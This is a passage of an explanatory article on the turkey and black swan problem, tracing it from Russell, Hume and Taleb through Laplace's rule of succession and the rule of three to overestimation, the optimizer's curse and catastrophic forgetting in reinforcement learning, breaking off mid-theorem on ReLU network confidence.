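# Overconfidence in learned policies and the black swan problem

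## What is the turkey problem, and what is a learned policy?

The turkey problem is a fault in learning from experience in which an observer grows more confident with every uneventful day, although those days carry little information about the rare event that matters. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, illustrated the problem with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with huge effects. A version of the problem occurs in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. This training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. If nothing went badly wrong during training, the policy may continue as usual in the one situation where it should have stopped.

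### A chicken, then a turkey

The turkey problem began as a story about a chicken, which Bertrand Russell told in 1912 in *On Induction*, a chapter of his book *The Problems of Philosophy*. He observed that domestic animals learn to expect food when they see the person who feeds them. Then one day the man who has always fed the chicken wrings its neck. Russell concluded that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

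Russell's chicken illustrates a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Any argument from past experience to the future assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using experience to justify that assumption is circular. Russell pointed out that the only futures we have experienced are those that are now past. On his account, repetition can at most make a conclusion probable. The probability approaches certainty as cases accumulate but never reaches it, and even this depends on a principle of induction that experience can neither prove nor refute.

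Russell hinted at what more refined views would have looked like in a passage about swans later in the chapter. He argued that a man who has seen a great many white swans may soundly conclude that all swans are probably white. Probability is relative to the data one has, so the existence of black swans does not show that he reasoned badly. But if he also knows that colour varies a lot within many animal species, he ought to be less sure. The chicken may likewise have reasoned well from its feedings, but it lacked a different kind of fact, about why people keep chickens, and no number of further feedings would have supplied it.

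Taleb uses a turkey less to question the logic of induction than to criticize people who trust a record without disasters. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), a turkey eats well for 1,000 days. Each day confirms to its "statistical department", with rising statistical significance, that the human race cares about its welfare. On day 1,001 it is killed. Business Insider's *The life of a Thanksgiving turkey* (2015) quotes a line from Taleb's book saying that the bird's feeling of safety "reached its maximum when the risk was at the highest". So the record can be worse than useless. Taleb's human example is a friend who bought a leveraged package of subprime loans because thirty years of history showed the trade to be safe, an argument the friend found unassailable.

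The confidence that a thousand quiet days justify can be partly calculated, but it depends on what one assumes about the days to come. Taleb advises shifting the burden of proof to the claim that something is safe. Without evidence that water is safe, one should decline to drink it, even if there is no evidence that it is poisonous.

Later writers have tended to merge the two birds. *The Epistemic Landscape* (2020), for instance, credits Russell with an "inductivist turkey". It also gives a statistical reason why the bird's mistake is easy to make. Until the first very large event occurs, a process that produces such events very rarely can look just like one that never does.

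### What makes a swan black

Europeans assumed all swans were white until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697. Taleb named a kind of event after them, and in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book, he lists its three features. It is rare, in the strong sense that nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable.

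The second mark separates Taleb from the philosophers. One black swan refutes "all swans are white" but harms nobody. Taleb cares about exceptions that dominate the total, such as a market crash that wipes out decades of bank profits.

Taleb also insists that whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer knows. In his later *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he again uses the example of the turkey, whose slaughter is a black swan for the bird but not for the butcher. Similarly, the attacks of September 11, 2001 surprised the victims but not the terrorists. The observer's model matters too. Taleb calls a rare and consequential event a grey swan if it is still consistent with the statistics one is using, so a crash may be grey to an analyst whose model allows for enormous losses and black to a colleague whose model does not. Acknowledging that an event is possible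 means it cannot be a black swan, as Business Insider remarks, but only for the person who acknowledges it.

The third mark matters least for machines, since a neural network does not usually explain its accidents afterwards, though its engineers may. Without that mark, a working definition of a black swan is a rare event of great consequence to which the observer's experience or model gave almost no weight.

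The term had entered machine-learning safety by 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) listed resilience to black swans among the field's research goals. The paper uses the term more loosely than Taleb does. One of its examples is a stop sign that a self-driving car should ignore because it is printed on a shirt, or because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Most drivers could imagine such a case if asked. These cases are difficult because there are so many of them and each rarely appears in the data.

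### Reinforcement learning, with a delivery robot

Picture a small wheeled robot that carries parcels across a town. Its engineers train it from May to September, and it never rains.

At each moment the robot is in some state: its position, its speed, the charge in its battery, what its cameras show. It takes an action, such as turning left or braking. The action moves it to a new state, partly by chance, and the engineers' program gives it a number, the reward. Say it earns points for a delivered parcel and loses points for delay and a great many for a crash. One trip from depot to door is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is the return. Training adjusts the policy so that the return becomes as large as possible on average. In symbols, with π for the policy and r₁ to r_T for the rewards along a trip, training tries to increase

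J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where E means the average over the trips that the policy might produce.

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but often it does not. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) discusses the MDP alongside a harder model, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent has access to only part of the state. The turkey's situation is partially observable because the state includes the calendar and the farmer's intentions, which the turkey can't see.

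Feedback in such problems often comes late. A wrong turn in the second minute may not affect the robot's reward until the twentieth. Many methods deal with this by learning a value estimate, Q(s, a), which predicts the agent's return if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. In the simplest variants, Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the action eventually leads to success. If the estimates are good, the policy can simply choose the action with the highest Q.

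The average in J(π) covers the trips that occur in training, which the engineers choose. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training, together with how often it meets each. For this robot, it contains thousands of dry pavements and no ice.

In an invented example, the robot has two routes to a customer. The long way round returns 8 points in any weather. A wooden footbridge returns 10 points when dry, but on one day in 200 an invisible film of ice covers it and the robot slides into the canal, for a return of −1,000. Over a whole year the bridge therefore averages 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or about 5 points, so the long way is better. After a summer of training, though, the estimate for the bridge is 10, because the learning algorithm has correctly averaged the returns from days without ice.

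### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether the robot could have been more careful depends partly on what kind of uncertainty it faced. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Latin *alea*, for the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge. More data of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but won't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

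A small text game in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows both kinds of uncertainty in a single event. An agent must get past obstacles such as a locked chest, and each has two tools beside it, for example a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a changed world, as if the lock had broken, the key never works and the hammer always does. When the key fails, the game returns the same message whether the cause is bad luck or a broken lock. The chance of bad luck is aleatoric uncertainty, and the agent's ignorance about whether the lock is broken is epistemic.

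An ideal agent starts with some probability that the rule has changed and updates it after each failure. The hammer becomes the better choice once that probability, p, exceeds the key's remaining chance of success, 0.8 × (1 − p), which happens at about 0.44. If the agent starts at 5%, one failure raises p to about 21% and a second raises it to about 57%, so it tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer. An agent that started at exactly zero would keep trying the key forever, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The turkey is worse off than either agent because nothing in its thousand days resembles a failed key, so it has no evidence to update on.

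The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what is known. A coin toss looks random until someone knows the coin's physical state in enough detail to predict the result. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly points out that recording one more feature can remove some of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty. If the robot had a thermometer, it could learn to predict much of the slipping that had looked random.

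There are also sharper criticisms. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers attach several different mathematical quantities to the same two words. The most popular recipe takes a collection of plausible models, measures the entropy (roughly, the spread) of their averaged prediction, and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. It counts whatever remains as epistemic. Say two models predict whether the robot will slip:

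- If one gives a 0% chance and the other 100%, the average is 50%, and the recipe counts the whole of the uncertainty as epistemic.
- If both give 50%, it counts all of it as aleatoric.
- If both learned in summer and both give 0%, it returns zero for each kind.

The last case is the turkey's. The recipe measures disagreement among models, but models with the same gap in their training data may agree. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn more generally that this disagreement can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. They add that an action can be the best possible one by the agent's own beliefs (Bayes-optimal) however badly those beliefs match reality. Russell's man with the white swans is an example.

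### Three things people call overconfidence

"The robot was overconfident" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

Overconfidence can mean that a value estimate is too high. For example, the robot estimates that the bridge is worth 10 points when it is worth about 5. Researchers can show this kind of overconfidence by comparing the estimate with the average return the agent actually collects.

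Overconfidence can mean that a stated probability is too high. Suppose the robot's software reports a 99.99% chance of crossing safely, but over the year it crosses safely 99.5% of the time. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of weather forecasting. If a model is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the occasions when the model predicts a 70% chance of rain. They noted that models were often overconfident, and that the greater challenge was calibration on data unlike the training data, which for the robot includes ice on the bridge.

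"Overconfident" can also mean only that the policy acts without caution. Many policies don't estimate value or safety. They output an action, or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions, which are easy to misread. A 99% probability for "cross the bridge" means that the robot will cross 99 times out of 100, not that it estimates a 99% chance of reaching the other side. In this sense, "overconfident" is an observer's description of behaviour, so the evidence has to come from what the robot did, such as whether it slowed down, turned back or called for help when conditions were strange. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase "competent errors" for a related failure, in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight and books one to the wrong city.

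One of the three can be wrong without the others being wrong. Adding 100 points to every value estimate would make them all far too high, but the robot would still take the same routes, because only the ranking matters. A robot with perfectly calibrated probabilities might still cross on ice if its engineers had chosen the reward badly, by setting the penalty for falling into the canal too low.

### From the bird to the robot

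Taleb's story is about observers, but it can also be applied to reinforcement learning. The feedings correspond to training episodes, the turkey's belief to the value estimate (or to the policy itself, if there is no value estimate), and the butcher to whatever the engineers left out of training. If the analogy holds, more training in fair weather will make the robot's estimates firmer and its behaviour more settled, but will leave it no better prepared for ice. Experiments can test this prediction.

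The analogy may not be exact. The turkey only watches, whereas the robot's choices affect what it observes. If the robot stops trying the bridge early in training, it will learn very little about bridges, icy or dry. The turkey also dies only once, while a robot in a simulator can fall into the canal ten thousand times and restart at the depot each time.

The largest difference between the turkey and the robot is that the robot has engineers who know that winter brings ice. Ice is a black swan for the policy, but the engineers can add it to the simulator before the robot encounters it. The turkey story should apply most fully to events that the engineers have not anticipated.

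## How much confidence do a thousand uneventful days justify?

A turkey that has been fed every morning for a thousand days can estimate its chance of being fed for another thousand, but the estimate depends on what it assumed before the first morning. Two reasonable sets of assumptions, neither of which accounts for slaughter, give estimates of 50% and 99.95%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the classic answer in the eighteenth century. Assume that every day has the same unknown chance p of a meal, independently of the other days, and that at the start all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of n meals in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 meals in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of one more meal after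 n of them:

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 1,000 days this comes to 1001/1002, or about 99.9%. The probability of m further uneventful days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the chance of another thousand is 1001/2001, almost exactly 50%. A turkey that followed Laplace would be nearly sure of being fed tomorrow but would give only even odds on surviving another thousand days, so it would be much less confident than Taleb's turkey. In *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the formula, Zabell (1989) applies the same calculation to the sun and finds that five thousand years of sunrises give only a 56% chance of four thousand years more.

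Many people have found this too cautious. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, called such probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge might raise. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, trace the caution to the starting assumption. Spreading belief evenly over all values of p gives zero probability to p = 1, so no run of successes can make it probable that success will always occur.

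In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting half of the initial belief on "always" and spreading the other half as Laplace had done. After 1,000 meals, the probability of "always" rises from 1/2 to 1001/1002. The chance of no breakfast tomorrow falls to about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under Laplace's rule, and the chance of another thousand days of meals is 99.95%. De Morgan expected further knowledge to raise the turkey's confidence, as Haldane's method does, but knowing about the slaughterhouse would lower it.

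Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different units of time. If the turkey counts its thousand days of life as one successful trial, the rule gives it a 2/3 chance of surviving another thousand days, instead of the 50% it gets by counting each day as a trial. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* offers forecasters a correction for this kind of inconsistency.

### The rule of three

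Statisticians who would rather not assume any starting beliefs can ask how large the daily risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each day carries an independent risk q, then n clean days have a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and take logarithms. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

q ≈ 3/n.

For the turkey, the upper bound on the daily risk is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true risk were higher, a thousand uneventful days in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

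The formula is popular in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when a published report gives a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster of their own. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3%. The 0.3% daily risk that a thousand uneventful days cannot rule out would kill about two turkeys in three over a year.

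The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such bounds. Take a robot with ten parts that have all run for the same 1,000 days without a fault. Adding ten bounds of 0.3% gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that something breaks each day. But the robot as a whole has also run for 1,000 days without a fault, so applying the rule to the whole robot gives a bound of only 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* says more generally, "It is better to be candid than conservative". It recommends putting everything one knows into the starting beliefs, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions.

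### Why the record cannot expose the butcher

Bayes' rule compares two explanations of the record by multiplying their initial odds by the ratio of the record's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

Suppose the butcher's plan is a meal every day up to day 1,000 and slaughter on day 1,001. Under this plan, the probability of the first thousand meals is 1. A rival explanation is that people feed the turkey with an independent chance of 0.999 each day, under which the probability of a thousand meals is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A turkey that starts with a 1% suspicion of the butcher should therefore end with

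0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.37) ≈ 2.7%.

A thousand meals have nearly tripled its suspicion. If the rival explanation is "a meal every day, for certain", the suspicion stays at 1%, because the record has a probability of 1 under both explanations. The suspicion would rise to 91% if the rival were Laplace's assumptions, under which a thousand straight meals had a chance of only 1 in 1,001.

| Assumption | Chance of the first 1,000 meals | Chance of a meal on day 1,001 | Chance of 1,000 more days of meals |
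|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace: any daily chance, all equally likely | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Haldane: half the belief on "always" | 50% | 99.9999% | 99.95% |
| A fixed chance of 0.999 a day | 37% | 99.9% | 37% |
| A meal every day, for certain | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The butcher comes on day 1,001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two explanations that fit the record perfectly make opposite predictions for the next morning.

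The example is somewhat unrealistic, because the turkey would have no reason to think of day 1,001 in particular. Suppose it spreads its 1% suspicion evenly over 2,000 possible slaughter days and puts the other 99% on being fed every day without exception. Each quiet day eliminates one possible date, so after 1,000 days half of them are gone and the suspicion that there is a butcher at all has fallen to about 0.5%. But the chance that he comes tomorrow is still about 1 in 200,000, roughly the same as on the first morning, because the quiet days were evidence only against butchers who would have come earlier.

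Being fed can even be evidence that the farmer means the turkey harm. *White Crows, Black Swans, and the Trouble with Inductive Logic* (2025) retells an example by the statistician I. J. Good. One world has a million birds, including 100 crows, all of them black. Another has two million birds, all of them crows, of which 200,000 are black and 1.8 million are white. A bird picked at random is a thousand times more likely to be a black crow in the second world, so seeing a black crow is evidence that some crows are white. Similarly, if farmers who sell birds by weight feed them more reliably than farmers who keep them as pets, each meal makes it more likely that the turkey is being raised for sale.

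### A small probability is not a small risk

Expected loss is probability multiplied by severity, and a clean record bounds only the probability. The delivery robot gets 10 points for a safe crossing, −1,000 for sliding into the canal and 8 for going the long way round, so the footbridge is the better route only if the chance of slipping is below 2/1,010, or about 0.2%. A thousand clean crossings show only that the chance is below 0.3%, so the engineers would need about 1,500. If the robot might knock somebody else into the canal, and the engineers set the penalty at 100,000, they would need about 150,000 clean crossings.

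Taleb adds that the rarer an event is, the harder its probability is to estimate. He calls this the inverse problem. People observe events, never the probability distribution that produced them, and many distributions can fit the same past but differ outside it. He estimates that it takes something like 3,000 days of data to pin down the probability of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000. This is the same factor of three as in the rule of three. When an event is too rare for the available data, the estimate has to come from a theory. In August 2007 an economist told the *Wall Street Journal* that markets had just seen events that should happen once in 10,000 years. Taleb's point was that the economist could not have learned that frequency from experience.

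Severity can be just as hard to estimate. In what Taleb calls Mediocristan, where distributions have thin tails, extreme cases hardly affect the total. Adding the heaviest person alive to a sample of a thousand people barely changes their combined weight. In Extremistan, where tails are fat, one case can exceed all the others combined, as Bill Gates's wealth would in the same sample. Taleb gives the example of a derivatives portfolio exposed to British interest rates. Close to 99% of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came on the day the European Monetary System collapsed, so an estimate of its risk that left out that day would have missed almost all of it.

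Fat tails also mean there is no typical disaster. Among the market losses Taleb examined, those worse than 5 units averaged about 8, and those worse than 50 averaged about 80. Analysts often summarize such a tail with an exponent, alpha, which describes how quickly larger events become rarer. Taleb estimated alpha more than 40,000 times from economic data and found an average error above 1. Even a smaller change in alpha can multiply the expected size of extreme losses by more than ten.

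He combines the two kinds of tail with two kinds of decision. Some decisions depend only on whether something happens, while others depend on how large it is.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Only yes or no matters** | Statistics works very well | Well-studied problems, but few real decisions are this simple |
| **Size matters** | Statistics works surprisingly well | The "fourth quadrant": do not base decisions on statistical claims |

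Taleb advises people in the fourth quadrant to change their exposure instead of improving their forecasts. They can cap the possible loss, which moves the decision into a safer quadrant, or keep spare capacity that looks wasteful in ordinary times. His demand for evidence of safety applies here too.

The turkey does not fit very well in the fourth quadrant. It can lose no more than its life, so its losses have no fat tail. A single event missing from its record is enough to make its confidence misplaced. Fat tails add a further difficulty, because even an observer who has lived through several disasters may have no idea how bad the next will be. The robot's training reward has no fat tail either, since the engineers' program never subtracts more than 1,000 points for a fall. But the harm to people on the towpath may be much greater than that penalty reflects.

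### Was induction to blame, or the list of hypotheses?

The statistician Dennis Lindley, in a hostile review of *The Black Swan*, rejected Taleb's distinction between ordinary randomness and something more radical, writing that "the calculus of probability is adequate for all cases of uncertainty and randomness". *White Crows, Black Swans, and the Trouble with Inductive Logic* sides with Lindley, using an argument close to Russell's. Europeans knew that colour varies among animals, so they could have given black swans a small probability in advance. On this view, the turkey reasoned correctly but considered too few possibilities.

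The arithmetic supports Lindley up to a point. A turkey that initially gives the butcher a 1% probability still gives it 1% after a thousand meals, whereas one that starts at zero can never raise its estimate. But the turkey needs some basis other than the meals for that 1%. *White Crows* concedes that nobody can give weight to every imaginable hypothesis (its example is Spider-Man) and recommends covering "plausible extensions" of what one knows. Deciding which extensions are plausible requires the kind of knowledge the turkey lacked.

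Considering more hypotheses also takes more computation. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot (2024) considers learners that try to predict how a stream of zeros and ones continues, where the true pattern belongs to a countable family. With unlimited computation, trying patterns in order of simplicity and Bayesian learning both always succeed eventually. When computation is limited, strategies that looked ideal can become severely restrictive. Even with unlimited computation, a learner that tries the simplest pattern first drops it only after it fails, so a turkey whose simplest pattern is "a meal every day" keeps it until day 1,001.

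Lindley denied that there is uncertainty to which no definite probability can be given. Economists call such uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. A paper by P. Davidson, excerpted on the page *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* in the MacTutor history-of-mathematics archive, equates Taleb's idea with Knight's. Davidson contrasts both with John Maynard Keynes's view that uncertainty is a feature of the world and not only of our knowledge. The turkey's uncertainty is of Knight's kind, because the butcher could resolve it at any time.

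Other statisticians objected more to Taleb's tone and the breadth of his claims than to his main point. *The American Statistician* ran several responses in 2007, which MacTutor also excerpts. R. Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average, but he questioned Taleb's example of a casino that suffered one of its largest losses when someone kidnapped the owner's daughter. Lund asked what exactly the casino was supposed to be modelling. A model of the gaming tables isn't meant to cover kidnapping, so the loss doesn't show that the model is bad. A. Brown, a friend of Taleb's, judged him "maybe 20 percent wrong", but thought that the error led him to overstate his case on matters central to statistical practice. P. H. Westfall and J. M. Hilbe accused him of making the turkey's mistake by generalizing to the whole profession from a few statisticians he had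 met who ignored outliers.

Taleb replied in the same journal that his criticism applied to a very narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He wrote that statistics had been astonishingly successful in areas such as measurement error, gambling and thermodynamics. The statistician Andrew Gelman usually agreed with Lindley but disagreed with him about this book. In *Dennis Lindley’s and Christian Robert’s reviews of The Black Swan* (2009), he suggested that Lindley had judged it by its statistical content, while Gelman had enjoyed it for its ideas and stories.

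### Knowing what farms are for

A turkey that understood farming would not need a thousand days of data. Laplace made the same point about the sun. He offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow, but immediately added that the odds were incomparably greater for anyone who knew what governs the days and seasons. Critics have long mocked him for the first claim, and Zabell points out that they usually leave out the second.

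Outside knowledge can also reduce confidence. A woman of 90 has woken up on nearly 33,000 mornings, and Laplace's rule would give her even odds of living another 90 years. Insurance tables, which Taleb cites, give her 4.7 years on average. Insurers base that figure on the deaths of other people rather than on closer observation of her. A turkey could similarly have learned of its danger by finding out that last year's flock was slaughtered.

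The blogger Scott Alexander uses this to criticize Taleb, who praises experience over theory. In *Book Review*, an essay on *The Black Swan*, he imagines a Californian who wins $1 from a friend on every dry day and pays $1,000 on every wet one. For months the bet looks brilliant to anyone who judges it only by results, but not to someone who looks up the chance of rain. His medical example compares a drug that gives half of patients a mild headache with one that kills one patient in 10,000. Most doctors would see happier patients on the lethal drug. By the rule of three, a doctor would have to treat 30,000 patients without a death to put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the risk, so the warning has to come from pharmacology or pooled records.

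Taleb's inverse problem leads to the same conclusion, since he says that rarer events need more theory. He adds that theories are fragile, and gives the example of Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who in 2004 described a new stability in economic life and had plenty of economic explanations for it. An explanation helps only if something besides the uneventful record supports it. A turkey could have theorized that humans are fond of birds, and that theory would have fitted all thousand days.

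### Does the argument paralyse action?

Even if no clean record proves safety, it can still be reasonable to cross a bridge or take a medicine. Refusing every risk can also cause harm, just as a turkey that refused all food would starve before the butcher came.

Taleb's map partly answers this objection, because it limits his distrust to decisions where the tails are fat and the size of the loss matters. He accepts the best available model elsewhere. But using the map requires knowing which quadrant a decision belongs in, and a quiet record can look much the same whether or not the tails are fat. Taleb treats cases he doesn't understand as if they belonged to Extremistan. That is a safe default for a bank with borrowed money, but applying it to everything unfamiliar brings back the paralysis.

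The decision also depends on what the robot gives up by being cautious. Avoiding the footbridge loses it two points a trip, which is worth accepting to avoid the risk of losing a thousand. But a robot that avoided every pavement it had not tested would deliver no parcels. Requiring evidence of safety is easiest to defend when there is a tolerable alternative and the possible loss is very large.

### A steady hazard and a change of regime

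Laplace's rule and the rule of three both assume that every day carries the same risk. Zabell explains that the logician W. E. Johnson stated this assumption more precisely in 1924, in a form now called exchangeability. A series of outcomes is exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Bruno de Finetti later showed that anyone who judges past and future days to be exchangeable must expect future frequencies to resemble past ones once the record is long enough, more or less regardless of their initial beliefs.

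The turkey's days are not exchangeable. It can eat a thousand meals and then be slaughtered, but it cannot be slaughtered after 400 meals and then eat 600 more. Its risk of slaughter depends on the date, so there is no single daily risk to estimate from the meals.

The robot's footbridge could involve either kind of danger. Suppose the bridge is icy one day in 200. If the engineers test the robot on a thousand days drawn at random from many years, the chance that it never meets ice is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the risk is lower than one in 200. If all the tests take place between May and September, the robot will never meet ice. Ten thousand more summer crossings would shrink the rule-of-three bound at least tenfold, but the bound would still apply only to the risk in summer.

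When conditions change in blocks, the number of blocks matters more than the number of days. A robot that has crossed the bridge several thousand times over three winters has still seen only three winters' conditions. Taleb's turkey would likewise have lived through at least two Thanksgivings in its thousand days, though his story doesn't mention them. Laplace's rule, applied to two survivals in two Thanksgivings, gives the turkey a three-in-four chance of surviving the next one, but the turkey could make this calculation only if it knew that Thanksgiving mattered.

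## How does reinforcement learning produce overconfident policies?

The turkey only counts meals, but a reinforcement learner also picks the action with the best record, gathers new data by taking that action, and stores what it learns in a neural network. Each of these steps can add false confidence, sometimes even when its data included the disaster.

### A disaster that never enters the average

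Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe one always returns 10. The risky one returns 11, except that with probability 1 in 100,000 it loses 1,000,000. Its true mean is

11 − 1,000,000/100,000 ≈ 1,

so the safe action is about ten times as good. The agent tries the risky action 10,000 times and averages the returns. The chance that no disaster occurs is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. In that case every return is 11, the average is 11, and the agent learns to prefer the risky action.

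This average is an unbiased estimate. If a thousand agents ran the same experiment, the mean of their estimates would probably be within a few points of 1. But no single agent would get an estimate near 1. About 905 of them would get 11, and most of the others would experience one disaster and get −89.

The agent's error bars don't reveal the risk either. All 10,000 returns are identical, so the standard error calculated from them is zero, while the true standard error is about 32. By the rule of three, 10,000 tries without a disaster rule out only a disaster risk above 3 in 10,000. The risky action is better only if the risk is below about one in a million, and showing that would take about three million tries without a disaster.

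### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes to a customer, each worth 8 points. Its estimates of the routes' values are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The robot takes the route with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such errors averages 0.85 points. Its estimate for the chosen route therefore averages 8.85 points, although the route is worth 8. The average overestimate would be 1.54 points with ten equally good routes and about 2.5 points with a hundred.

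This is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to that paper. When one option is far better than the rest, errors seldom change which one looks best.

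Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning, has a maximum of this kind inside its learning rule. After taking action a in state s, collecting reward r and landing in state s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. As Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning*, the maximum makes the target too high on average, and the excess then spreads backwards to the estimates for earlier states. In a chain of ten decisions like the robot's choice among three routes, with γ = 1 and fresh errors of the same size at each step, the excess at the start would be about 8.5 points.

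The standard correction, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. The first set selects the action and the second evaluates it:

r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′).

If Q₁ overrates a route by luck, the error of Q₂ on the same route still averages zero. In the three-route example, the Q₂ value of the chosen route averages exactly 8. When the routes differ, the method's estimates are slightly low, because Q₁ sometimes selects a route that isn't the best. Statisticians often use a different correction, a hierarchical Bayesian model, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the estimates are noisy.

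Double Q-learning became harder to apply when networks replaced tables of estimates. The deep Q-network (DQN) had reached human-level scores on many Atari games, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that it substantially overestimated values in some of them. The paper introduced Double DQN, which uses a delayed copy of the network as the second set of estimates. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the copy's errors are correlated with the original's, so some overestimation remained. Their method, which trains both sets of estimates, reduced overestimation further and outscored Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

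Newer algorithms train a separate network, called a critic, to estimate value. Özalp (2026) writes in *Stochastic Actor-Critic* that critics still tend to overestimate systematically, and proves an upper bound on the overestimation. This bound grows with the variance of the critic's estimates.

None of this helps if the disaster is missing from both sets of experiences. Both sets of estimates then put the risky action at 11, with no variance to indicate the risk. Maximization makes the problem worse. If the agent tries ten risky actions like this one 10,000 times each, the chance that it sees a disaster from every one is less than one in ten billion. At least one action will therefore almost certainly have no observed disaster, and the agent will choose it.

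### A better policy meets less danger

An agent in a simulator may crash hundreds of times before it learns to steer. Those crashes should protect it from the turkey's mistake of expecting no disaster because it has never seen one, but *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) explains why the protection can fade.

A DQN keeps its recent experience in a replay buffer, a store from which the training program draws examples at random. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error on those examples, which amounts to minimizing

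Σ d(s) × (error at s)²,

where d(s) is the share of examples that come from state s. That share depends on the policy. Say the robot crashes on one trip in ten at first, and on one trip in 5,000 once it has improved. A buffer that holds the last 1,000 trips starts with about 100 crashes in it. Later, it contains no crashes at all about 82% of the time. Errors about crashes then cost nothing in training, and adjustments made for ordinary driving can overwrite what the network had learned about them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

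Raising the penalty for a crash doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the crash. Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting, since a hundred early crashes make up a tenth of the first thousand trips but only one in 10,000 after a million. Lipton and colleagues observed agents in toy problems repeatedly returning to catastrophes they had once learned to avoid. Their hypothetical example is a self-driving car that must occasionally hit a few pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

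They say that an agent does not forget in this way if it stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. That is true of entries the agent does not update, but an agent that keeps exploring can still forget. Suppose the agent moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new return. In the two-action example, one disaster lowers the estimate for the risky action from 11 to about −9,989. After 917 uneventful tries, the estimate is back above 10, and the next disaster is on average 100,000 tries away.

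### Confidence far from the data

A network produces an output for any input, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

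Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this fact to prove a theorem about classifiers:

1. Take an input x and scale it up to αx, letting α grow. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the path eventually enters one region and stays there.
2. Inside that region the score for each class changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical slopes, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit for almost every x.
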